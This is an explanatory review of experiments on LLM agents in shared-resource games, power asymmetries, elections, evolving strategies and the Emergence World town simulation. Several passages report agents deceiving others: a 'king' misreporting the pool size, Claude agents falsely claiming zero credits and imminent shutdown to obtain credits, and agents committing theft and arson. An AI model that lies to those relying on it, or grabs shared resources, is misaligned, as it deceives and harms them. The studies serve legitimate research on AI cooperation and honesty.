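In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether language models could look after a shared resource, which was a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. In each round, agents with equal rights privately decided how much to take, then discussed the results and reflected on them.

Rehm's version of the fishery shows how such a resource works. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. If the lake holds $S_t$ fish and agent *i* catches $r_{i,t}$, the next round starts with

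$$S_{t+1} = \min\Bigl(C_{t+1},\; 2\max\bigl[0,\; S_t - \textstyle\sum_i r_{i,t}\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where *C* is the capacity of the lake. From a full lake of 100, the group can catch 50 in every round for ever. If it catches 70, the lake recovers only to 60.

Later studies take five measures from GovSim. Survival time is the number of rounds before the resource collapses, and survival rate is the share of runs that reach the last round. Efficiency compares the total catch with the largest sustainable catch. Over-usage is how often agents take more than a sustainable amount, and equality is how similar their total earnings are.

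According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), only a small fraction of models in the original study sustained the resource, mostly because the others could not reason about long-term consequences. Larger closed models sustained it more often. A prompt explaining what would happen if everyone overfished also helped.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models can often keep a shared resource from running out. In Borah's symmetric game, five of the six models in the main comparison kept a shared pool alive for all 12 rounds in every run. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in 40 per cent of its runs. Rehm's agents, which run on eight models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, kept an abundant fishery going for 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of the runs that had no laws.

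Some of this success may come from explicit rules. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, point out that models may recall cooperative strategies from their training data when a prompt states how actions lead to payoffs. Their simulation leaves out the payoff formula, so agents must infer the effects of fishing from results. Agents can also punish one another at a cost, and they vote each round on a common rule for how much to catch. Models still differed systematically in whether they sustained cooperation.

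### When demand exceeds supply

Researchers have recently moved from testing whether agents can conserve a resource to testing when they stop. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. They told each agent to keep its own electricity running and did not let the agents talk or see one another's past choices. After using their own supplies, the agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve per round. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled.

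GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could refill by at least 11 units a round. When it could refill by at most 9.17 units a round, all three drained it. The average reserve dropped below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, and the agents then had less energy for themselves.

Agents could have sustained the reserve despite the shortage by switching off some flexible demand or contributing surplus energy. The researchers calculated that even selfish agents would sustain it with a discount factor of 0.95. The observed depletion looked more like the calculated outcome for a factor of 0.90, so the models behaved as if they gave later rounds too little weight.

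The allocation rule did nothing to prevent shortages, but when requests exceeded the reserve, it gave each agent the same fraction of what it had asked for.

### A boss or a king

Borah's simulation tests unequal power. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars that doubles after each round, up to the same maximum. An agent that takes $z_i$ from the pool in a round earns

$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{P_{\text{left}}}{4},$$

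where $P_{\text{left}}$ is what remains after everyone has taken their share. Taking 3 dollars earns the agent 1 and costs each of the four 0.75. The agent gains 0.25, and the group as a whole loses 2.

In the symmetric game, all four agents choose at the same time and can each take up to 30. In the second version, a boss has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the three workers took. In the third, a king also moves last and can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

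| Dominant agent | Average survival rate, six models | Change in survival rate, eleven models | Change in equality, eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – | – |
| Boss | 47% | −34.5% | −4.3% |
| King | 23% | −72.7% | −14.6% |
| King who can misreport | 13% | −87.3% | −28.6% |

The changes are relative to the symmetric game, where equality was nearly perfect. Survival and equality fell together because one agent could cause both the inequality and the collapse. Across the eleven models, the pool tended to last less time when the dominant agent's share of the remaining pool was larger (correlation −0.86).

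Models differed greatly in how well they sustained the pool. GPT-4o did so in every run with an honest king, who took little until a large final withdrawal. GPT-4o mini's king took 96 per cent of the remaining pool on average, and the pool never lasted beyond the first round. Yet in a separate test, GPT-4o mini correctly answered every question about the sustainable amount. When asked, o4-mini detected every false announcement, but its pools collapsed after about one round when the king could misreport.

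Each model played only five runs per game. The human experiment that inspired the design is also a poor guide to the effects of power over time. James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker had 280 people play in groups of four, but each group played only once, so no king had to protect the pool for a later round.

### Elected leaders

A leader can also guide a group without extra rights. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). In each of up to six cycles, four candidates propose policies and the other agents vote. The candidate with the most votes becomes leader, and the winning policy goes into every agent's prompt. The leader then publishes a report on the harvest and opens the discussion. Every agent still decides privately how much to take.

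Competitive candidates for leader try to earn more than the others, individualistic ones want to earn as much as possible, prosocial ones favour the group, and altruistic ones favour the group even at their own expense. Voters mostly chose prosocial and altruistic candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes.

Across all models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total and survived 128.6 per cent longer than groups without leaders. However, the groups also differed in membership, because those with elections contained four agents with strong characters, while those without leaders contained only neutral agents.

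The table shows two sets of results in which the prompts encouraged honesty. Survival is the share of runs that lasted all six cycles.

| Leadership | Survival, 8 agents (GPT-4o) | Equality, 8 agents | Survival, 20 agents (GPT-4.1) | Equality, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.76 | 0% | 0.85 |
| Elected, average of all groups | 63% | 0.79 | 90% | 0.70 |
| Fixed prosocial leader | 90% | 0.97 | 100% | 0.95 |
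| Fixed competitive leader | 0% | 0.78 | 10% | 0.81 |

Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better on both measures than groups that held elections, so the fairer procedure did not produce the most equal outcome. But the permanent leader did better only because the researchers had chosen a good one. With a competitive permanent leader, most groups collapsed almost at once. Elections protect a group from being stuck with such a leader.

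The character of the candidates explains much of the inequality under elections. In the 20-agent groups with one candidate of each kind, the altruistic candidate took 0.31 units per cycle and the competitive one took 6.55. These groups scored only 0.61 for equality, although 90 per cent of them survived.

### Laws that agents write themselves

Rehm goes further by letting agents change the rules. After each round of fishing, agents can propose laws as short Python programs that set catch limits, move money, impose penalties or remove a member. A checker tests each program before the agents vote. If a majority approves a law, the computer enforces it in every later round. Each agent needs seven fish per round. An agent that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings starves and leaves the game for good.

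Under abundance, the lake can supply 50 fish per round and the group needs 35. Self-written laws raised the share of runs that reached the end without starvation from 52.5 to 75.0 per cent. A run could count towards this share even if members had been exiled by law, so all five did not necessarily remain. The gain is uncertain, because its p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.211 after a correction for six comparisons.

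Under fatal scarcity, the lake's sustainable yield gradually falls to 28 fish, enough for four agents. No run without laws avoided starvation, and only 2.5 per cent of runs with laws did. The agents often proposed removing someone but rarely approved it. Across all three levels of supply, bills whose preview named the agent to be removed made up 16.9 per cent of proposals. Only 1.6 per cent of these bills passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of proposed catch limits.

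Many removal bills were also badly designed. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills that named victims would have removed at least two agents, although the lake's final yield required removing only one. Only one of those 91 bills passed.

Two changes each raised the success rate under fatal scarcity to 27.5 per cent, or 11 of 40 runs. When the models reasoned at length before proposing and voting, they passed more removal laws, and all 11 successful groups had lost members. When the group started with a treasury of 100 units, agents mostly wrote laws to share it out, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the rate only to 15.0 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

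### What voters accept as fair procedure

To find out why removal laws failed, Rehm asked models to vote on the same law under different conditions. These were one-shot votes outside the fishing game, so they do not show how a group's views change with experience.

In one test, voters considered a law that removed an agent either immediately or in a later round. The law passed 8.3 per cent of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, and 54.7 per cent of the time when the removal came later and the preview showed no effect. Ignorance of the removal does not explain the gap, because 66.7 per cent of voters who saw the usual summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their written reasons. Voters who saw the full program code approved fewer laws overall, but they still approved delayed removals more often (35.4 per cent) than immediate ones (4.2 per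 cent).

Another test added a sentence to the voters' prompt. When it said that removing another agent required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law met, approval for removal fell by 28 percentage points. When it said that the removed agent would not survive, approval fell by only 10 points. The models therefore responded more strongly to rules of due process than to the harm itself, but only when the prompt stated those rules.

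Voters applied different standards to themselves than to other agents. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85 per cent of the time when the bill turned out to remove another agent, but only 3 per cent of the time when it turned out to remove Qwen itself. In the single-vote test under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal in 34 per cent of votes. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, while adding one about self-interest cut it to 2.5 per cent. These large swings make it hard to attribute a stable sense of fairness to these models.

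### Whether equality and survival rise together

The results differ across experiments. The table shows how equality and survival changed, with Rehm's Gini coefficients converted to equality. For Rehm, survival means reaching the end without starvation.

| Study and change | Survival | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Faulkner and colleagues, 8 agents: elections added | 0% → 63% | 0.76 → 0.79 |
| Faulkner and colleagues, 20 agents: elections added | 0% → 90% | 0.85 → 0.70 |
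| Faulkner and colleagues, 20 agents: prosocial leader added | 0% → 100% | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Rehm, abundance: laws added | 52.5% → 75.0% | 0.92 → 0.96 |
| Rehm, fatal scarcity: longer reasoning added to laws | 2.5% → 27.5% | 0.91 → 0.83 |
| Rehm, fatal scarcity: treasury added to laws | 2.5% → 27.5% | 0.91 → 0.91 |

Both measures can rise when the group has enough for everyone and the problem is that members take too much. They can diverge when some members bear more of the burden of survival than others, as when altruistic candidates hardly fish or a group exiles a member. Rehm's two ways of reaching 27.5 per cent show that readers can infer little from the survival rate alone about who bore that burden.

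The length of a run also affects equality. The 20-agent groups without leaders took all 100 units of fish in the first cycle, so their score of 0.85 covers only that cycle. Groups that lasted six cycles had more time for small differences to add up. Comparing equality between short and long runs is therefore misleading without the total harvest or survival time.

### When an equal split is a focal point

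An equal split can also be a focal point, an option that players choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. Two agents that must agree on a division may settle on 50 each for this reason, even if neither cares about fairness. The Q-learning agents had only three options, and one was exactly half, which made the equal split easy to find.

The prompt can give language models a stronger hint. In the collective-risk game, Qwen paid roughly the fair share when the prompt mentioned an equal split twice, but stopped doing so once Huynh and colleagues removed both mentions.

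Identical agents can end up with equal shares without any agreement. Borah's symmetric groups consist of four copies of one model with the same role and instructions, run at a temperature of zero, so the copies tend to take the same amount. Near-perfect equality in such a group is weak evidence about whether the model would share with a partner who had less.

A better test makes the starting positions unequal and removes any need to coordinate. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms and gave one of them more apples. In one game, the richer agent could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. In another, it could press a button to give the other agent extra apples without reducing its own reward. Selfish learners had no reason to press either button and did not do so. Guilt-prone agents pressed both significantly more often, even when giving reduced their own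 reward.

In a third game, the poorer agent could destroy the richer one's remaining apples without gaining any. Envious agents did this, which made the outcome more equal but left nobody better off.

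## Cooperation across generations of agents

In most of the experiments so far, the same agents play from start to finish. In others, newcomers replace the least successful agents and learn from the rest. Vallinder and Hughes ran the best-known experiment of this kind in December 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models.

### The donor game step by step

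1. Twelve agents running on the same model read the rules, and each writes a one-sentence strategy.
2. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, a program pairs the agents, and one of each pair is the donor and the other the recipient. They swap roles in the next round.
3. The donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner gave in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. It then decides how much to give, and the recipient receives double.
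4. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the group survives. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores and adapt them into strategies of their own.
5. Everyone starts again with 10 units. The experiment runs for ten generations.

An agent that receives in the last round ends up richer than one that gives, so each generation plays the game twice, and the program selects agents by their average result. The agents know that the better half survives but not how many rounds there are. With 12 agents and 12 rounds, some agents must meet more than once, although Vallinder and Hughes state that no two do. These repeat meetings matter little because a donor's prompt doesn't list the donor's earlier meetings.

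The highest possible mean is 30,720 units. If every donor gives everything, the donors hold nothing after round 1 and the recipients hold 10 + 2 × 10 = 30. In round 2, those with 30 units give them all away, and their partners receive 60. The amount doubles in each later round, so after round 12 half of the agents hold 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units and the other half hold nothing:

$$\text{mean} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 30 \times 2^{11} = 30{,}720 .$$

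A moderate change in how much donors give can produce a steep curve of final wealth. The mean would be about 5,400 units if every donor gave 80 per cent, but only 394 if every donor gave half.

### Results for three models from 2024

Average wealth rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell for GPT-4o and barely changed for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the best run of each model, the average share donated grew by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and shrank by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. Cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o runs, while in several Gemini runs it rose for a while and then fell sharply.

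Claude did not succeed reliably either. Cooperation grew in three of its five runs, where the first generation gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average, but not in the other two, where it gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum of initial cooperation. Five runs are too few to establish this, because the three successful runs would have the three highest opening donations one time in ten even if those donations had no influence. The supplement plots ten more Claude runs but gives no opening donations for them.

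The agents' written strategies suggest how donations could climb. One Claude agent in the first generation opened by donating 40 per cent and then gave the average of the donations it saw, so a group of such agents would stay at 40 per cent. A Claude agent in the tenth generation opened with 62 per cent and then gave a weighted average of what it saw plus 19 percentage points, up to a cap of 89 per cent. A group following that rule would reach the cap within a few rounds. In GPT-4o's example strategies, the opening donation fell from 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

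In a second version, donors could also spend *x* units to destroy 2*x* of the recipient's units. Claude's average wealth rose, Gemini's fell substantially and GPT-4o's changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in only 0.06 per cent, so the punishments themselves can hardly have caused Claude's gain. The threat of punishment may have helped, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. But Claude's runs varied so much that chance could explain the difference.

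When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the history to the recipient's last donation, Claude's rise became weaker and Gemini's small gains disappeared. A longer history can reveal justified refusals, which image scoring ignores, and it also gives a donor more information about how generous the group is. The experiment does not separate these two benefits. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the overall pattern.

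### Selection or rewriting

Donations can rise over generations without selection if newcomers tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they have read. Claude's newcomers often did, while GPT-4o's were often less generous than the survivors. Selection looks weak, since survivors had been more generous than the eliminated agents in six generations of the best Claude run, and chance alone would produce about five. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out a bias in how newcomers rewrite strategies.

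A later experiment on a different task included the missing control. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In one market, wrong answers cost money. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and Claude wrote each new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In the control, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random.

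Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market and from 38 to 67 per cent in the control. The control's rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it was half as large as the market's. The donor game had no such control, so it is unclear how much of Claude's rise there came from selection.

GPT-4o's decline may also be specific to the donor game. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in several kinds of network while their prompts evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every network and in English, French and Hindi, but its stability depended heavily on the type of network.

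### Tournaments of written strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), models wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in advance. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each described 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in words, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In a noisy version, each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping.

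A population has 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, a player draws a random strategy from those with its attitude. After everyone has played everyone else, the program picks a player with probability proportional to its total payoff, and a copy of that player replaces a randomly chosen one. This procedure, called a Moran process, repeats until all 12 players have the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude's probability of taking over would equal its share of the starting population.

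The average payoffs per round show why the starting mix matters. Aggressive ChatGPT-4o strategies earn 1.81 points against each other, 2.09 against cooperative strategies and 2.26 against neutral ones. Cooperative strategies earn 1.55 against aggressive ones and about 3 against cooperative or neutral ones. With four players of each attitude, the average payoffs from a player's 11 matches add up to 27.2 for a cooperative player and 22.8 for an aggressive one. With eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, both totals are 21.4. Aggressive strategies won 14 per cent of the runs that started with equal numbers and 66 per cent of those that started with eight aggressive players, almost exactly their two-thirds share of that starting population.

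Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the tournaments with four newer American models, and *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated them with four Chinese models. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive players when models received the plainest of three prompts. The results for the two older models come from 100 runs per condition, and the rest come from 500.

| Model | Even start | Even start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
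|---|---|---|---|---|
| If attitude made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
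| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |

Without noise, aggressive strategies were at a disadvantage for nearly every model, old or new. Noise removed much of that disadvantage, and all of it for DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a player can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate. Noise also lowered the scores of cooperative strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 2.99 points against each other without noise. With noise, they averaged 2.07, less than the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players earn in the long run.

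### Which model differences lasted

Claude's results from an even start hardly changed between the two versions. With the plainest prompt and no noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs ended 4 per cent aggressive, 49 per cent cooperative and 47 per cent neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ended 2, 49 and 49. Zúñiga Bolívar interprets this as a stable disposition. But results in the other conditions were less stable. When runs started with an aggressive majority, aggressive takeovers fell from 36 to 12 per cent without noise but rose from 41 to 60 per cent with it.

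OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in the donor game, whereas the company's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer American models in the tournaments. The games differ, and GPT-5.4 Mini is an imperfect successor to GPT-4o because it is a small model, but the 2024 ranking of companies clearly does not predict the newer results.

Models from the same company or country also do not necessarily behave alike. With an even starting mix and no noise, takeovers by aggressive strategies were seven times as frequent for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When prompts disguised the game as a real-life situation, Flash had the higher rate, 24 per cent against 19. The four Chinese models ranged from 1 to 9 per cent and averaged 5 per cent, the same average as the four newer American models. Zúñiga Bolívar groups Kimi and Qwen as resistant to aggressive takeover, but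 the table supports this for Qwen only when there was no noise. With noise, Qwen had the highest takeover rate of all ten models from both starting mixes.

Prompts mattered about as much as models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the rate at which aggressive strategies took over after starting in the majority rose from 12 to 59 per cent. That increase spans almost the whole range across the ten models. In 2025, self-criticism had already raised the payoff of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies against cooperative ones from 2.09 to 2.57.

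The strategies were also translated into code by different models. ChatGPT-4o coded both older models' strategies, the newer American models each coded their own, and GPT-5.4 Mini coded all the Chinese ones. A change between an old and a new Claude may therefore partly reflect which model wrote the code. When DeepSeek V4 recoded a tenth of the Chinese strategies, the share of aggressive takeovers moved by at most 4 percentage points per model with the plainest prompt. But the number of model and prompt combinations in which cooperative players won most often rose from 6 to 9 out of 12. That count is not very informative, because cooperative and neutral strategies cooperate almost fully with each other, so chance largely decides which of them wins.

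Each model and prompt has only one set of 75 strategies. Five hundred runs give a precise estimate of how those strategies evolve, but another 75 from the same model might behave differently.

### Group size and group selection

In a two-player game, a strategy can punish a defector without hurting anyone else. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies larger groups, where strategies lack this advantage. It simulates 512 users who each choose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and a selfish or collective attitude. The models write the strategies and the code in advance. In each generation, users play in random groups, then compare payoffs with a random peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude under the Fermi rule.

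The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100 at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91 | 15 | 56% | 19% |

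Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the better results in small groups. Collective users may spread even if they earn less than selfish users in the same group, as long as all-collective groups do much better than the rest. Such groups are common only when groups are small. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 random groups of four has only collective members, while a group of 64 almost never does.

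Another explanation that fits the public goods game equally well is that selfishness has less of an advantage in small groups. Each contributed unit doubles and the group shares it equally, so a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. The contributor therefore loses a net 0.5 units in the small group and 0.97 in the large one. Willis and colleagues also found that the number of games per generation did not affect the results much. If group selection were the main cause, more games should weaken the effect, because each user's good and bad luck with groups would average out.

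GPT-5.4 Mini did well in both studies, but through cooperation in one and selfishness in the other. In the two-player tournaments without noise, its cooperative strategies usually beat its aggressive ones. In the group games, its selfish users made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64 and 80 per cent in the collective-risk game. A strategy in these group games receives only the number of others who cooperated, not who defected.

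Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population favoured a fairer contributor. This finding concerns population size rather than group size, since the groups still had six members.

### Generations and model releases

Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a new generation in the donor game could represent users replacing agents that do worse than other people's, or companies replacing a prompt or model that underperforms. The four kinds of experiment differ in who does the selecting, which payoff they base it on and how often they do it.

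| Experiment | Who selects | On what payoff | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor game | A program that keeps the richer half | Units held at the end | After two games of 12 rounds |
| Two-player tournaments | A program that copies high earners more often | Points against all other players | One replacement after each full tournament |
| 512 users | Simulated users who copy better-paid peers | Points in their own games | Every generation, 2,000 times |
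| Arithmetic market | Bankruptcy, then copying of profitable agents | Income minus fines or running costs | Every round |

None of these processes creates a new model. All ten generations of Claude agents in the donor game run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the only change between generations is a sentence of strategy. This resembles operators copying one another's prompts more than a company releasing a model with new weights. A company also decides what to train for and can test a model for cooperation before release, a step the experiments leave out.

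The analogy is also weak in how it treats payoff. Simulated users see a peer's earnings and copy whatever earned more. Willis and colleagues point out that their model omits brand loyalty, the cost of switching and every other preference unrelated to payoff. The simulation may be realistic in one respect, since a user who looks only at their own results has no reason to count the losses their agent causes others.

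Selection on price could change behaviour that no buyer has considered. In a second market, Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for each token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word, and did not penalise wrong answers. An answer earned 100 units, but a typical agent at the start used about 310 tokens. It therefore lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Token use fell by almost half over the 25 rounds, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. Cooperation could decline in the same way if the cheapest agents were less cooperative. Real customers would probably notice wrong sums, but harm to third parties is easier to miss.

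The pace of selection in the simulation is hard to translate into real time. If users reconsidered their choice of agent once a week, 2,000 generations would take 38 years, and companies would replace every model many times in that period. Willis and colleagues therefore say that their simulation shows the direction of selection but not its speed. Selection could be far faster if operators let software rewrite and replace prompts automatically.

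Affonso's comparison of successive models, described earlier, looks at actual releases. Cooperation did not change in the same direction at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It should have if users' choices were pushing all companies towards more cooperative models, or all towards less cooperative ones.

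## Simulated societies and mixed populations

In repeated games, researchers decide who meets whom and which moves each agent has. A simulated society leaves much of this to the agents, so the outcomes are richer but their causes are harder to identify. In Smallville (2023), Stanford researchers gave language-model agents a memory and a routine for reflecting on it, and the agents formed believable relationships over a few simulated days. In Project Sid (2024), as Akkil and colleagues recount, the company Altera placed large populations of agents in Minecraft for four hours, and the agents took on specialised roles and spread a religion.

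Each of these projects used models from a single company. Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI built Emergence World to compare models from different companies and mix them in one town.

### How Emergence World works

The experiment ran five copies of the same town for 15 days. Each copy started with the same ten agents, in roles such as scientist, conflict mediator and resource strategist. Four copies each used a single model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three agents on Grok, three on Gemini, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

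Each turn, an agent reads a prompt with its role, needs, memories and relationships, then acts by calling tools. More than 120 tools let it move, talk, write, vote and pay others, but also punch, steal and set buildings on fire. Some tools work only in certain places; for example, an agent must be at the town hall to vote.

Agents lose energy constantly and die when they run out. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with only three. It can get more by asking for gifts, stealing, or presenting its achievements for a grant that the other agents vote on. Agents can also pass laws with the support of 70 per cent of the population. A law can change the constitution, redistribute credits or permanently remove an agent.

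The prompt calls violence criminal, but it also lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "influence", one of an agent's four needs. The conflict mediator's role description recommends physical confrontations. The crime figures therefore partly measure how a model resolves conflicting instructions.

### Survival, crime and inequality

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes as a share of actions | Gini coefficient | Verified lies |
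|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0% | 0.48 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3% | 0.51 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6% | – | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | – | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4% | 0.59 | 12 |

The rate for the mixed world follows from its 237 crimes and the rates of its individual agents. The figures in the table come from the paper, but other published counts differ. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reports 180 crimes for the Grok world. In the company's announcement, Akkil and colleagues report 183 for that world and 352 for the mixed one.

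The GPT-5-mini world had few crimes but also little cooperation. Its agents never voted, formed almost no relationships and failed to do what they needed to stay alive. All ten died within seven days. All ten Gemini agents survived, although crimes kept rising throughout the run. The Grok world ended within four days.

The Claude world was the only one in which every agent survived and none committed a crime. Its agents added 32 articles to the constitution and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, with 98 per cent of votes in favour. Akkil and colleagues call this rubber-stamping, but the voting rule may partly explain the high approval rate. The proposer's vote counts automatically, and a proposal passes as soon as six other agents support it, so agents who might have opposed it later never get to vote. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this explanation.

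The mixed world had the most gifts and the highest measured inequality. Its agents voluntarily transferred 4.44 credits per agent per day, compared with 1.40 in the Gemini world and 0.81 in the Claude world. Its Gini coefficient of 0.59 covers only the three survivors, and means that the richest held about 90 per cent of the three agents' combined credits. This coefficient is not directly comparable with the values for ten agents, because the maximum possible coefficient depends on group size.

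### Why the world without crimes had the most verified lies

The tool log records every punch, theft and fire, but it doesn't distinguish lies from other messages. Akkil and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, examine all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible deception. They then checked each flag against the records of credits, votes and other events.

| World | Flags | Verified lies | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
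|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than half of the 81 flags were for verified lies. The automatic judge overcounted because it had access to the agents' statements but not the records needed to check them. When a Gemini agent complained that another had stolen 5 credits and started a fire, the judge flagged the complaint as a fabrication, although both acts are in the log. It also classed sincere offers to pay for votes as lies. Repetition also raised the count, since a lie told to five agents produced five flags. The 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes.

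The judge also missed some lies. It received 50 actions at a time, with long messages cut short, so it was likely to overlook misleading omissions. When a request to the judge failed, the software marked the whole batch as clean.

In nearly all the verified lies in the Claude world, an agent told others that it had no credits left, was about to shut down and needed one credit, while the ledger showed that it still had some. In the declared experiments, agents openly planned to spread false claims to see whether others would believe them. Akkil and colleagues count these experiments separately because it is debatable whether an announced experiment is a violation.

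The prompts may explain why agents that never stole were willing to lie. They label violence, theft and arson as criminal but do not label lying that way, although the paper elsewhere lists deception among the prohibited acts. An agent can therefore exaggerate its need when asking for credits without doing anything labelled criminal.

The Claude world's lead also depends on how lies are counted. A false claim about a balance is easy to check, but half of the flags in the Gemini world concerned stories that no record could confirm or refute. The Claude agents also had more time to lie than the Grok agents. They told 18 lies over 150 agent-days, or 0.12 per agent per day, while the Grok agents told 4 in at most 40 agent-days, or at least 0.10.

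The judge flagged nothing in the Claude world during the first nine days, so a one-week test would have found these agents completely honest. Akkil and colleagues argue that the first week already shows where a world is heading, which may be true of crime and survival but was not true of honesty in this world.

### Does company change behaviour?

Akkil and colleagues also argue that an agent's behavior depends partly on the agents around it. They compare each model's crime rate in self-play with its rate in the mixed world.

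| Model | Crime rate, own world | Crime rate, mixed world | Agents in mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 2 |

Grok's behavior changed the most. Its three agents in the mixed world committed 10 crimes in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the all-Grok world's rate. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the restraining influence of a mostly peaceful majority. If the actions were independent, the difference would be too large to be due to chance. But they came from only three agents in one run, and one agent, Blackbox, committed nine of the ten crimes.

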